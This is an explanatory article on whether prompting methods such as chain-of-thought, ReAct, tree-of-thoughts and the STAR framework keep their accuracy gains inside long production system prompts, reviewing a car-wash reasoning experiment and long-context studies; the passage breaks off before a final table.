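# Do prompting methods such as chain-of-thought, ReAct and tree-of-thoughts keep their benefits under long, realistic system prompts?

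## What are these methods, and how does a production prompt differ from the prompts they were tested in?

Chain-of-thought, ReAct and tree-of-thoughts are ways of prompting a large language model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Researchers, most of them at Google and Princeton, introduced the three methods between January 2022 and May 2023 and reported large gains from each on some benchmark problems. The prompts in those experiments contained a problem, usually a few solved examples, and little else. A production prompt, which a company writes for a product built on a language model, contains a page or several pages of standing instructions on who the assistant is, how it should write, which tools it may call and what it must refuse. A method that helped in the experiments may not help as much in a production prompt.

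### Why writing out steps can change the answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product of n factors:

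p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on everything to its left, and that includes what the model itself has just written.

Suppose a shelf holds 18 jars, and a clerk sells 7 and then adds 2 boxes of 6. A model asked how many jars are now on the shelf could answer at once, but it would have to produce "23" without writing any intermediate steps. If it first writes "18 − 7 = 11" and "2 × 6 = 12", it only has to add two numbers that are now in its input.

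The content of the steps matters, and extra text alone does not seem to be enough. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model write a row of dots before each answer, the same length as the equation the problem required. With the dots, the model solved 6.4% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, compared with 6.5% when it answered directly and 14.3% when it reasoned in words.

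A model's early mistakes affect what it writes next, just as its early successes do. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that around 60% of GPT-4's step-by-step attempts at an arithmetic puzzle had already failed after the first step, or about three words. The rest of the prompt also affects the output, since a rule about tone or length at the top can influence every token the model writes, including its reasoning. This is the basic reason to doubt that a method's gain will carry over unchanged to a production prompt.

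### The system prompt and the three methods

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user message. A very short one (this sample and those below are invented) might read:

```
You are a support assistant for an online shop.
Answer in a friendly tone, in at most three sentences.
Never promise a refund on an order older than 30 days.
```

**Chain-of-thought (CoT)** prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. In the original version the prompt contains solved examples that show each step, and the model continues in the same manner. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that a single sentence can do much of the same work:

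```
A shelf holds 18 jars. A clerk sells 7 and puts out 2 boxes of 6.
How many jars are on the shelf now?
Let's think step by step.
```

Wei and colleagues used eight solved examples to raise the accuracy of PaLM 540B, another Google model, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues used the one sentence and no examples to raise the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7% on the same problems. Even in these bare prompts, the gain depended heavily on the model and the task. CoT lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA from 3.2% to 1.6%, and left PaLM 540B's accuracy on one-step arithmetic problems unchanged at 94.1%.

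**ReAct**, short for reasoning and acting, is meant for agents, that is, models that can call tools or operate some environment. It prompts the model to alternate written thoughts, actions, and observations of what the actions returned:

```
Write a Thought about what you need to find out next.
Then write one Action: search[topic], lookup[phrase] or finish[answer].
Read the Observation that comes back before your next Thought.
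```

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines its method by expanding what an agent can choose to do. At each step, the agent chooses from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions available to it and L is the set of all possible texts. When it chooses an action from A, the environment returns an observation. A text from L, called a thought, has no effect outside the model and only adds to the context for the next choice.

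Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with prompts that used the same examples with the thoughts removed, using PaLM 540B. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent completed 71% of 134 games with thoughts and 45% without. Both figures are for the best of six prompts, and ReAct averaged 57% across its six. On WebShop, a simulated store with over a million products, the success rate was 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without. The gains in question answering were smaller: 27.4% against 25.7% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, and 60.9% against 58.9% on Fever, a fact-checking set. Chain-of-thought alone, without access to Wikipedia, scored 29.4% on HotpotQA, higher than ReAct. After reading a sample of the answers, Yao and colleagues concluded that looking things up reduced invented facts, but that the fixed alternation of thought and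 action made the reasoning less flexible.

Later work disputes the source of the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the solved examples and the test problem, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. If that is right, it matters a lot for deployed agents, because developers can seldom supply a solved example that closely resembles each incoming request.

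**Tree-of-thoughts (ToT)** has the model generate several partial solutions, rate them, and extend or abandon them in a search. Its standard test is the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The method needs at least two prompts, one to propose steps and one to rate them. The first of these follows the pattern of a prompt that *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024) prints for the same game:

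```
Propose: Numbers left: 4, 9, 10, 13. Combine any two. List six possible next steps.
Rate: Numbers left: 4, 4, 10. Can they still make 24? Sure, maybe or impossible?
```

An ordinary program runs the search. It asks the model for candidate first steps, has it rate each one three times, keeps the best five, asks for next steps from each of those, and repeats until three equations have used all the numbers. On 100 relatively hard games, GPT-4 succeeded 7.3% of the time when it answered directly, 4.0% with CoT and 74% with ToT. Because the program makes many calls to the model, Yao and colleagues also gave CoT a hundred attempts per game and counted a game as solved if any attempt was right, which raised CoT to 49%. ToT fell to 45% when the program kept one candidate per step instead of five. Search helped less on the easier GSM8K problems, where GPT-4 scored 90% with a simple version of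 ToT and 86% with CoT.

*Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026) classes chain-of-thought (CoT) as a single-prompt scheme and tree-of-thoughts (ToT) as a multi-prompt one. A line in a system prompt such as "consider several approaches and pick the best" borrows the idea of ToT, but without a program that stores, rates and discards branches, the model still writes in one left-to-right pass.

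All of these scores come from models from 2022 and 2023, and many current models write out long reasoning without being prompted to. The original results still matter here because they gave the methods their reputation, and because of the kind of prompt used to produce them.

### How bare the original prompts were

The CoT prompt for math problems consists of eight solved examples, roughly 440 words in all, with no rules about role, tone, length or policy. Wei and colleagues tested how robust the gain was by having different people write the reasoning, swapping in other examples, and changing the order and number of examples. CoT generally kept a clear lead on the arithmetic problems. But every prompt was still a list of solved problems, so the tests don't show whether the gain would last if the prompt also contained other instructions.

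Kojima and colleagues separated reasoning from answer formatting even more cleanly by using two calls. In the first, the model reasoned freely after the trigger sentence, with no format requirement in the prompt. In the second, the software fed the reasoning back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and the model completed it. A deployed assistant usually has to reason and satisfy the format in the same response.

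ReAct prompts contain only one to six examples, but they are longer because each example is a full record of thoughts, actions and observations. The ToT prompt that proposes steps in the Game of 24 has one example. Some of these prompts are close in length to what a small product might use, but they differ much more in content because they contain so few rules.

### What a production prompt contains

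A production prompt is a system prompt used in a deployed product. It typically mixes several kinds of material, as in the following table, where the lines are again invented:

| Part | Sample line |
|---|---|
| Role | You are the booking assistant of an airline. |
| Style | Be warm and brief. Do not use technical terms. |
| Format | Return a JSON object with the fields "reply" and "action". |
| Tools | Call the booking tool only after the customer has confirmed the details. |
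| Policy | Customers may not change a basic economy ticket. |
| Exceptions | If the airline cancelled the flight, offer a refund in any fare class. |

Some of these lines have nothing to do with how the model reasons. Others are competing rules, which work against the instruction to reason. Examples include "Be brief", at least if the model applies it to its reasoning as well as its reply, and a requirement to return a JSON object that has no field for reasoning.

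Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, measured how long such prompts are and how many constraints they contain. They collected the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from GitHub (including those of the coding tool Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus) and 10 from industrial use, and combined them with user requests to make 707 test instructions. The average instruction had 11.9 constraints and 1,723 words, and the longest had 15,630 words, counting the user request. The average instruction in IFEval, the most widely used test of instruction following, has fewer than 50 words.

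The average is about four times the length of the CoT math prompt. It probably overstates the length of a typical production prompt, because Qi and colleagues chose agents with complex instructions and tool specifications, and a simple chatbot may need far less. They sort the constraints into those on format, such as Markdown or paragraph length, those on meaning, such as tone or completeness, and those on tool use, such as the type of each parameter. Many constraints apply only under certain conditions, so the model must first work out whether those conditions are met. Developers also convey some constraints only through sample outputs.

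Policies and their exceptions can themselves require reasoning. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, each with a written policy. In the shop, a customer can exchange an order only after delivery, and can return or exchange it only once. At the airline, the free baggage allowance depends on both membership tier and cabin class. The booking software does not check the allowance, so the agent has to find the right rule, combine it with the customer's record and enter the number of bags to charge for. Writing out the steps might well help here. A long production prompt can therefore increase the need for reasoning while also containing instructions that discourage the model from writing it out.

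### Measuring whether a benefit survives

To say whether a method keeps its value in a long prompt, one needs four accuracy figures: with and without the method, in a short prompt and in a long one. The benefit of a method is its accuracy minus the accuracy without it, everything else in the prompt being equal:

benefit(short) = accuracy(short, with) − accuracy(short, without)

benefit(long) = accuracy(long, with) − accuracy(long, without)

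The retained benefit is the second as a share of the first:

retained benefit = benefit(long) ÷ benefit(short)

Two invented cases show why all four figures are necessary. They share the same results in the short prompt.

| | Without the method | With the method | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Long prompt, case A | 35% | 41% | 6 points |
| Long prompt, case B | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

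In case A the retained benefit is 6 ÷ 30, or 20%. In case B it is 100%, although accuracy with the method has fallen from 70% to 60%. Someone who measured only the "with" column would see a decline in both cases and might blame the method in both. The drop in that column always splits into two parts:

drop with the method = drop without the method + drop in benefit

For case A this gives 29 = 5 + 24. The long prompt made the task slightly harder and removed most of the method's benefit. For case B it gives 10 = 10 + 0, so the long prompt made the task harder with or without the method, and the method helped as much as before. A developer in case A has reason to look for competing rules, or to drop the method if the remaining 6-point gain doesn't justify the cost of its extra text. In case B, dropping the method would lose 30 points.

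An experiment that tests a single style of prompt at two lengths can measure only the total drop in performance. The most direct test so far of moving a method into a production prompt used another framework, STAR, which has the model set out the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order.

The measured benefit also depends on which baseline counts as "without" the method. On HotpotQA, ReAct scores 1.7 points higher than acting without thoughts but 2.0 points lower than CoT. A model trained to reason unprompted may still reason after the CoT instruction is deleted, so the measured benefit can be close to zero in a prompt of any length. The retained benefit then means little, because its formula divides by a number near zero, and it is better to report the two benefits in points.

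## What happened when a reasoning framework was moved into a real production prompt?

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, works on InterviewMate, a tool that suggests answers to people during live job interviews. Its system prompt tells the model to use the STAR steps (situation, task, action, result), which job applicants usually learn to describe their past work. In February and March 2026, Jo ran two experiments on whether STAR also helps a model reason, the first with short test prompts and the second with the InterviewMate prompt. With STAR in a 10-line prompt, the newer of two Claude models gave the right answer every time. In the production prompt, the same model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

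### The car wash question

Both experiments used a single question. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 100 meters away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question comes from a February 2026 Mastodon post in which the distance was 50 meters and four chat assistants all recommended walking.

Many models get the car wash question wrong. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, tested 53 models on the 50-meter version with no system prompt and a forced choice between "drive" and "walk". On a single call, 11 models chose "drive", the correct answer. Over ten calls each, 5 models were right every time and 33 were never right, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in Jo's first experiment. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% chose "drive". The test comes from Opper, which sells access to models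 and tools for adding context to prompts, and the post recommends adding context. The test shows how hard the question is, but it did not compare prompting methods.

The distance seems to mislead the models, though it should make no difference to someone who wants a clean car. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and compared the probabilities that seven open-weight models gave to "walk" and "drive". Six favored walking at short range and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

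### STAR in a short prompt

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 trials each. The role was an expert advisor. The profile described a user named Sarah, at home with a 2022 Honda Civic in the driveway. The retrieved notes imitated what a product might fetch from stored documents, and included the fact that the car needed a wash after a road trip. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each success rate.

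| Contents of the system prompt | Answered "drive" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| Role | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 | 62–97% |
| Role and profile | 6 of 20 | 12–54% |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 of 20 | 75–100% |
| Role, STAR, profile and retrieved notes | 20 of 20 | 83–100% |

STAR therefore raised accuracy by 85 points over the role alone. The profile raised it by only 30 points, even though it gave the model every fact it needed. The difference between STAR and the profile is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

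Jo attributes the gain to the Task step. Without STAR, the model can go straight from "100 meters" to "a short walk" and never mention the purpose of the trip. STAR makes it complete a line that begins with "Task" before it recommends anything. That line was mainly about the car in all 17 correct answers, for example getting it to the car wash, and about the person in the 3 wrong ones. Once the model has written a line about moving the car, it is much more likely to conclude "drive", even though it could have inferred everything in that line from the question.

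This is a good explanation, but the match between Task lines and answers doesn't prove it. A model already likely to answer "drive" may also be more likely to write a Task line about the car. Jo could have separated the two possibilities by supplying the Task line and letting the model complete the rest, but only compared finished answers.

When the model gave a wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then corrected nearly all the failures without STAR and 2 of the 3 with the role and STAR, but not the single failure with STAR and the profile. Jo suggests that a wrong answer is harder to abandon once the model has written a structured argument for it. That may be true, but the evidence comes from only four failed trials with STAR, and the follow-up question was a leading one.

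### The same framework inside InterviewMate

In March, Jo switched to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared the 10-line prompt (the role and STAR) with InterviewMate's full system prompt of more than 60 lines. The four steps had the same descriptions in both. In the production prompt, they sat between a list of principles for interview answers and a list of rules on style and accuracy. Several of those rules could compete with STAR:

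| Rule | How it might interfere |
|---|---|
| "Lead with specifics, not generalities" | The model may open with a recommendation instead of describing the situation. |
| "Use 30-60 words for most answers" | Four steps and a conclusion get about 12 words each, at most. |
| "Use concrete numbers and metrics" | The only number in the question is the misleading distance. |

Other rules were unrelated to the car wash, such as never rounding a figure from the candidate's background and using bracketed placeholders when the model lacked a real example.

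Jo ran the production prompt with two profiles, one written around a job at Anthropic and a default one for a job at OpenAI. Software classified each answer by matching phrases, using 14 patterns for recommendations to drive and 9 for recommendations to walk. Another 12 patterns detected any statement that the car had to be at the car wash.

| System prompt | Answered "drive" | Stated that the car must be there | Did both |
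|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lines, with STAR | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Production prompt, Anthropic profile | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Production prompt, default profile | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Jo ran the short prompt another 100 times to check that the perfect score was not a fluke, and the model passed and stated the constraint in all 100 runs. The difference between the short prompt and either version of the production prompt is far larger than chance would explain.

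Jo calls the loss "instruction dilution" and attributes it to instructions competing for the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The model may then neglect a reasoning procedure in the middle of a long prompt and follow rules that are more specific and easier to satisfy, such as a word limit. Jo did not measure attention and lists doing so as future work.

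More specifically, according to Jo, the production prompt pushes the model to give its conclusion first, and the reasoning that follows only justifies it. The main evidence is one transcript, in which the model opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then went through the four STAR steps. It then said that the user has to drive because the car is what needs washing, and ended by recommending driving. Someone who read to the end would get the right advice, but if a tool displays text as the model writes it, a candidate in a live interview might already have said "walk" aloud.

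The March results also led Jo to correct the February paper. Jo had started that work after InterviewMate answered "drive" in a routine session while other assistants said "walk", to find out which part of the prompt produced that answer. Jo now reports that the answer was not reproducible and thinks it was probably a quirk of one profile. The corrections also say that the short test prompts never represented the product's real prompt, and that the contributions measured for each part (85 points for STAR, 10 for the profile and 5 for the retrieved notes) do not hold in a complex prompt. STAR may have worked in an earlier, simpler version of the production prompt, but Jo did not test one.

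### Does late reasoning explain the failures?

The transcript is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is not one of the 40 production trials. Jo ran it by hand with a third profile, and the distance in the answer is 50 meters. That profile also had the short STAR prompt pasted into its custom instructions, which InterviewMate places at the end of the system prompt. STAR therefore appeared twice, the second time just before the question, which may be why the model wrote out the steps at all. The steps still did not quite work, since the Action line suggested walking over first and then driving the car. The model stated the constraint clearly only in a comment after the fourth step.

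The 40 trials allow a better test. If the model reasoned soundly but too late, its wrong answers should usually mention that the car must be there. With the Anthropic profile, none did. With the default profile, the counts imply this breakdown:

| Default profile, 20 trials | Stated the constraint | Did not state it |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "drive" | 2 | 4 |
| Did not answer "drive" | 5 | 9 |

Only 5 of the 34 failures across both profiles contained the correct insight, so sound reasoning that came too late can explain at most those 5. In the other 29, the model apparently never identified the constraint. The phrase-matching software may have missed some statements of the constraint, particularly in answers written in an interview style, but it would need to have missed a great many to change this conclusion.

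Models also notice the constraint and ignore it without a production prompt. In about a tenth of the failures in the February experiment, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 everyday requests with a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. GLM-5.1 recognized the problem and went ahead anyway on 44.0% of all items, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 13.2%. So even the 5 late insights in Jo's trials may not have come from a rule about answer order.

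Order could still matter in a different way. A model that opens with "walk" may justify that answer for 50 words and stop without ever mentioning the constraint. This would fit the Anthropic results better than Jo's account, in which correct reasoning arrives late. Checking it would require knowing how many of the 40 answers opened with a recommendation, which Jo does not report.

The prompt also may not ask for the conclusion first. "Lead with specifics, not generalities" most naturally means "be concrete". Jo cites two blunter rules, "Point first" and a 30-word maximum, but neither is in the default version of the prompt that Jo published. They may belong to another style setting or to a profile's custom instructions.

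Several other things changed along with the rules. The model's role went from expert advisor to job candidate, and the prompt told it to treat what followed, a question about a car wash, as an interview question. The production prompt also used "STAR" in two senses. It set out the four steps, but it also told the model to draw on the candidate's "STAR stories", meaning prepared anecdotes about past work. A model could reasonably interpret STAR as a format for anecdotes and ignore it when answering the car wash question.

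Length alone seems a less likely cause. Without the profile text, the production prompt has roughly 400 words, about as many as the eight solved examples Wei and colleagues used to first demonstrate chain-of-thought. It is much shorter than the average agent instruction that Qi and colleagues collected. It does contain many rules, but they can't be the full explanation, because the two profiles shared the same base prompt and still scored 0 and 6 out of 20, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. Jo suggests that the richer Anthropic profile led the model to take on the interview role more fully. No trial tested this, and none used a prompt between 10 and 60 lines.

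### What the missing conditions allow

Of the four figures that the retained benefit requires, Jo measured only those with STAR on Sonnet 4.6:

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Without STAR | With STAR | Largest possible benefit in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-line prompt | not run | 100% | 100 points |
| Production prompt, Anthropic profile | not run | 0% | 0 points |
| Production prompt, default profile | not run | 30% | 30 points |

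The last column follows because accuracy without STAR can't be below zero. With the Anthropic profile, STAR cannot have improved accuracy in the sample, whatever the missing figure is. With the default profile, it added 30 points if the production prompt scores 0% without STAR, and nothing if the prompt scores 30% without it. STAR may have lowered accuracy with both profiles.

These limits are quite uncertain because there were only 20 trials. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 2.5% when p is about 0.17. A result of 0 out of 20 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, so STAR could have a real benefit of up to about 17 points with the Anthropic profile. For the default profile, the 95% interval runs from 12% to 54%, so the benefit could be as large as 54 points.

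The missing figure for the short prompt also matters, because Sonnet 4.6 may do better than the 0% that Sonnet 4.5 scored with the role alone. The informal evidence conflicts. The newsletter post *The Car Wash Test* describes a single chat in which Sonnet 4.6 got the question wrong and conceded only on the third turn. In *The Carwash Test*, Horrocks (2026) tried a version with a distance of 100 feet on several assistants, including Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking on and off, and described no failures by a Claude model. Two months later, *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) reported that Sonnet 4.6 passed without STAR when the amount of thinking was left to the model. Jo's March trials all ran with thinking off, because setting the temperature (which controls how random the output is) disabled it.

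These are single runs in consumer apps, and the app itself may affect the answer, so they can't replace a proper baseline. In the May runs, GPT-5.2 with thinking off failed in ChatGPT and passed in Microsoft's Copilot, although the Copilot version of the question also told the model to use only its own reasoning.

If Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 60% of the time (an invented figure) with STAR removed from the 10-line prompt, STAR's benefit there would be 40 points instead of 100. If the production prompt scored 0% without STAR, then 60 points of the 100-point drop with the Anthropic profile would come from the prompt making the question harder in general, and 40 from STAR no longer helping. If Sonnet 4.6 instead scores 0% on the short prompt without STAR, as Sonnet 4.5 did, the whole drop is a loss of STAR's benefit. The missing Sonnet 4.6 baseline also weakens Jo's suggestion that newer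 models make better use of STAR, because the rise from 85% on Sonnet 4.5 to 100% on Sonnet 4.6 could just mean that the newer model finds the question easier. Running both prompts again without the STAR lines would settle most of this.

The February experiment does report all four accuracy figures, but for a much milder change, which was adding a profile to the prompt. STAR raised accuracy from 0% to 85% when added to the role alone, and from 30% to 95% when added to the role and profile. Its benefit fell from 85 points to 65, or about 76% of the original. Here the benefit shrank because the profile alone already prevented some of the failures, and accuracy with STAR went up. The profile contained relevant facts about the user and the car, with no rules on how to answer. This suggests that what a developer adds to a prompt matters more than whether they add anything, although the profile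 was short.

### Other models and other questions

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the production-prompt comparison, with STAR or any other framework. Jo used only Claude models and lists chain-of-thought, ReAct and tree-of-thoughts as methods still to test. Some evidence does exist on whether STAR's benefit in short prompts extends beyond Claude.

Wang, in *The Car Wash Problem*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, repeated five of the six February conditions with Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The pattern was very different:

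| Contents of the system prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 75% |
| Role | 0% | 25% |
| Role and STAR | 85% | 20% |
| Role and profile | 30% | 80% |
| All parts | 100% | 100% |

Giving Qwen the role of an expert advisor lowered its score by 50 points before STAR entered the prompt, and adding STAR to the role changed little (5 correct answers became 4). Wang instead describes the results as a reversal, with profile facts helping Qwen and STAR helping Claude. If the 50-point result is sound, a short role description can do more damage than a reasoning framework can repair, which is worrying for production prompts, since almost all of them assign a role.

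There are reasons to doubt that it is sound. Qwen ran with thinking on and a limit of 10,240 tokens, whereas Jo's limit was 512, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. The post names Qwen3-14B as a co-author. It gives the same confidence interval for 15 correct answers out of 20 as for 16 out of 20, so at least one interval is wrong. Its analysis of the model's reasoning also finds an explicit statement of the constraint in only 5% of the trials without a system prompt, although 75% of those trials ended in the right answer. The quoted examples are still of some interest. In one wrong answer, Qwen described the task as getting to the car wash, much as in Claude's failures. In one correct answer, it started with the same description and then corrected it, so a poor Task line can still lead to a right answer when a model has room to reconsider.

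A single question also can't show whether STAR makes a model take account of the hidden constraint or just pushes it toward "drive". Li and colleagues address this problem with pairs of questions. In one version the constraint applies, as when someone wants to wash a car. In the other it doesn't, as when someone wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, and walking is fine. Their measure, selectivity, is the difference between how often a model picks the constrained option in the two versions:

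S = P(drive | washing the car) − P(drive | buying a gift card)

A model that always answers "drive" would get full marks on Jo's question but have a selectivity of zero. This may be relevant to the default profile, where 4 of the 6 correct answers never mentioned that the car had to be there. With the short prompt, every answer mentioned it, which is better evidence that STAR worked as Jo says it did. However, Jo did not test a version of the question in which walking is right.

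Li and colleagues tested three short prompt prefixes on 100 such pairs, covering many everyday situations, with four models and no system prompt. One prefix was a generic chain-of-thought instruction, one asked for the conditions necessary to reach the goal, and one asked the model to break the goal into steps or resources. The last two are similar to STAR's Task step. Only one of the 12 combinations of prefix and model showed a reliable gain, and it was small. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.04. The chain-of-thought instruction changed selectivity by about 0.01 or less in either direction. GPT-5.4 started at 0.61, so it had room to improve.

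On this evidence, the 85-point benefit Jo measured in February may be unusual even for short prompts. Methods that barely help in a short prompt have little benefit to lose in a long one. But the standard format in the paired test required the answer on the first line, so any steps a model wrote came after it had chosen its answer, unless it reasoned before the visible reply.

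## Does the length of the prompt alone weaken step-by-step reasoning?

Many models become less accurate as their input grows, even when the added text is only spaces. This doesn't necessarily reduce the benefit of chain-of-thought, because accuracy without it falls too. The benefit held steady or grew in most of the few studies that measured it at several lengths. However, those studies used padded questions and long documents, not system prompts full of rules.

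### The same question at five lengths

For the FLenQA dataset in *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote 300 true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. For example, the model reads in one sentence that Ethan is in John's living room and in another that the room has a marble floor, and must say whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. The researchers put the two facts into texts of about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, padded with passages from books, other questions in the set, or repeated copies of the relevant paragraphs.

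Five models from 2023 averaged 92% accuracy on the shortest texts and 68% at 3,000 tokens. The decline was already clear beyond 500 tokens. Accuracy also fell when the padding only repeated the relevant paragraphs, so distraction by irrelevant text can't be the whole explanation.

Levy and colleagues also measured the effect of CoT. They compared two versions of each prompt, one that asked only for the answer and one that asked the model to show its steps and ended with a sentence beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way". On the shortest texts, CoT added about 10 points for GPT-3.5, 6 for Mistral Medium, and 2 each for Mixtral 8x7B and Gemini Pro. It added nothing for GPT-4, which already answered almost every question correctly. As the texts grew, the benefit stayed roughly constant for GPT-3.5 and the two Mistral models, increased for GPT-4, and turned negative for Gemini Pro.

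Three of the five models kept close to 100% of the benefit from step-by-step reasoning, even though their accuracy fell. GPT-4's benefit probably grew because its direct answers became less accurate, which left more room for improvement. But a benefit of a few points was too small to offset an average loss of 24 points.

Length may also interfere with the step-by-step method itself. On longer inputs, most models more often gave the answer before the steps and less often copied both key facts into the steps. The odds of a wrong answer were about 3.6 times as high when the answer came first, and 3.1 times as high when the steps left out a key fact. These ratios don't prove that the poor steps led to the wrong answers, because length may have caused each separately.

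### Losses when the model can still find the facts

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that a model can do worse on a long input even when it hasn't overlooked the relevant passage. They put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between, and checked whether models could repeat the relevant passage word for word. With essays by Paul Graham as filler, Mistral 7B recited a list of 50 variables and the question exactly in 99% of trials, but its accuracy at adding three of those variables fell from 68% to 2%.

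Du and colleagues then removed the distraction in stages, first replacing the essays with spaces and later masking the filler so that the model could not attend to it. With the filler masked, the only remaining difference is the greater distance between the facts and the question. In another test they put the spaces before the whole problem, which is the closest match to a long system prompt followed by a short user message. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for Llama 3.1 8B with 30,000 tokens of filler. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

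| Task | Reasoning in the prompt | Essays | Spaces | Masked filler | Spaces before the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 variables | Asks for step-by-step thinking | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| GSM8K | Supplies worked steps | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| MMLU | Asks for the option number only | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

The losses with masked filler are surprising because the model has access to the same text as in the short version. Du and colleagues link these losses to a positional bias that models acquire in training.

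The addition task used only CoT prompts and MMLU used only prompts without CoT, so none of these figures measures the benefit of CoT. The results do show that asking a small model to think step by step doesn't stop its accuracy from falling as the prompt gets longer.

Larger models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o still solved every addition problem but lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The Claude results are hard to use because the rows for two tasks contain identical numbers, which looks like a copying error.

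Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the model copy out the relevant text, then asked the question again in a new prompt with only the copied text. When the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Ordinary CoT can also bring the relevant facts closer to the answer, but it leaves the long text in the input.

### Irrelevant text and newer models

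Real documents can lower accuracy more than spaces do. Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025, *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*) added Wikipedia pages, financial documents and news articles to GSM8K problems, filling up to 90% of the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. The number of correct answers fell by 62.5% for GPT-4o and 51.7% for Llama 3.1 405B, but only 3.6% for the reasoning model o1-preview. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because each test used a new sample of 56 questions. The prompt also misleadingly described the added text as context the model might find useful.

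A small amount of irrelevant text can also reduce accuracy. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Grok-3-Beta's reasoning steps fell from 43% to 19% as the number of irrelevant statements in five-step math problems rose from 1 to 15. Errors increased faster on problems that needed more steps. Neither experiment compared prompts with and without CoT.

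More recent models vary widely in how much a long prompt affects them. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put a long passage of Shakespeare before each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which has no built-in reasoning, dropped only from 91.2% to 89.8%. The passage shortened Qwen3.5-27B's responses by 19% with thinking mode off, and shortened its reasoning traces even more with thinking on. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, hid invented facts in a condensed version of Balzac's novels. Gemini 2.5 Flash drew inferences from these facts almost perfectly at lengths of up to a million tokens, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 58.5% across all lengths and 48% at its maximum of about 175,000 tokens.

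The location of the relevant information may explain some of this variation. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Scores fell sharply with length when the evidence was scattered across the text, but stayed fairly stable when it was in one place. The number of dependent reasoning steps mattered about as much as length. For each factor, the predicted score was about 1.6 or 1.7 points lower at the upper quartile than at the lower quartile. These are statistical associations across different questions. They describe accuracy only with CoT, because every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

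### What CoT adds on long inputs

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Matters*, measured the difference directly. They gave seven models 449 multiple-choice questions about inputs of roughly 10,000 to 128,000 tokens, with and without CoT. The two smallest models did not gain consistently. For the other five, the benefit in points was:

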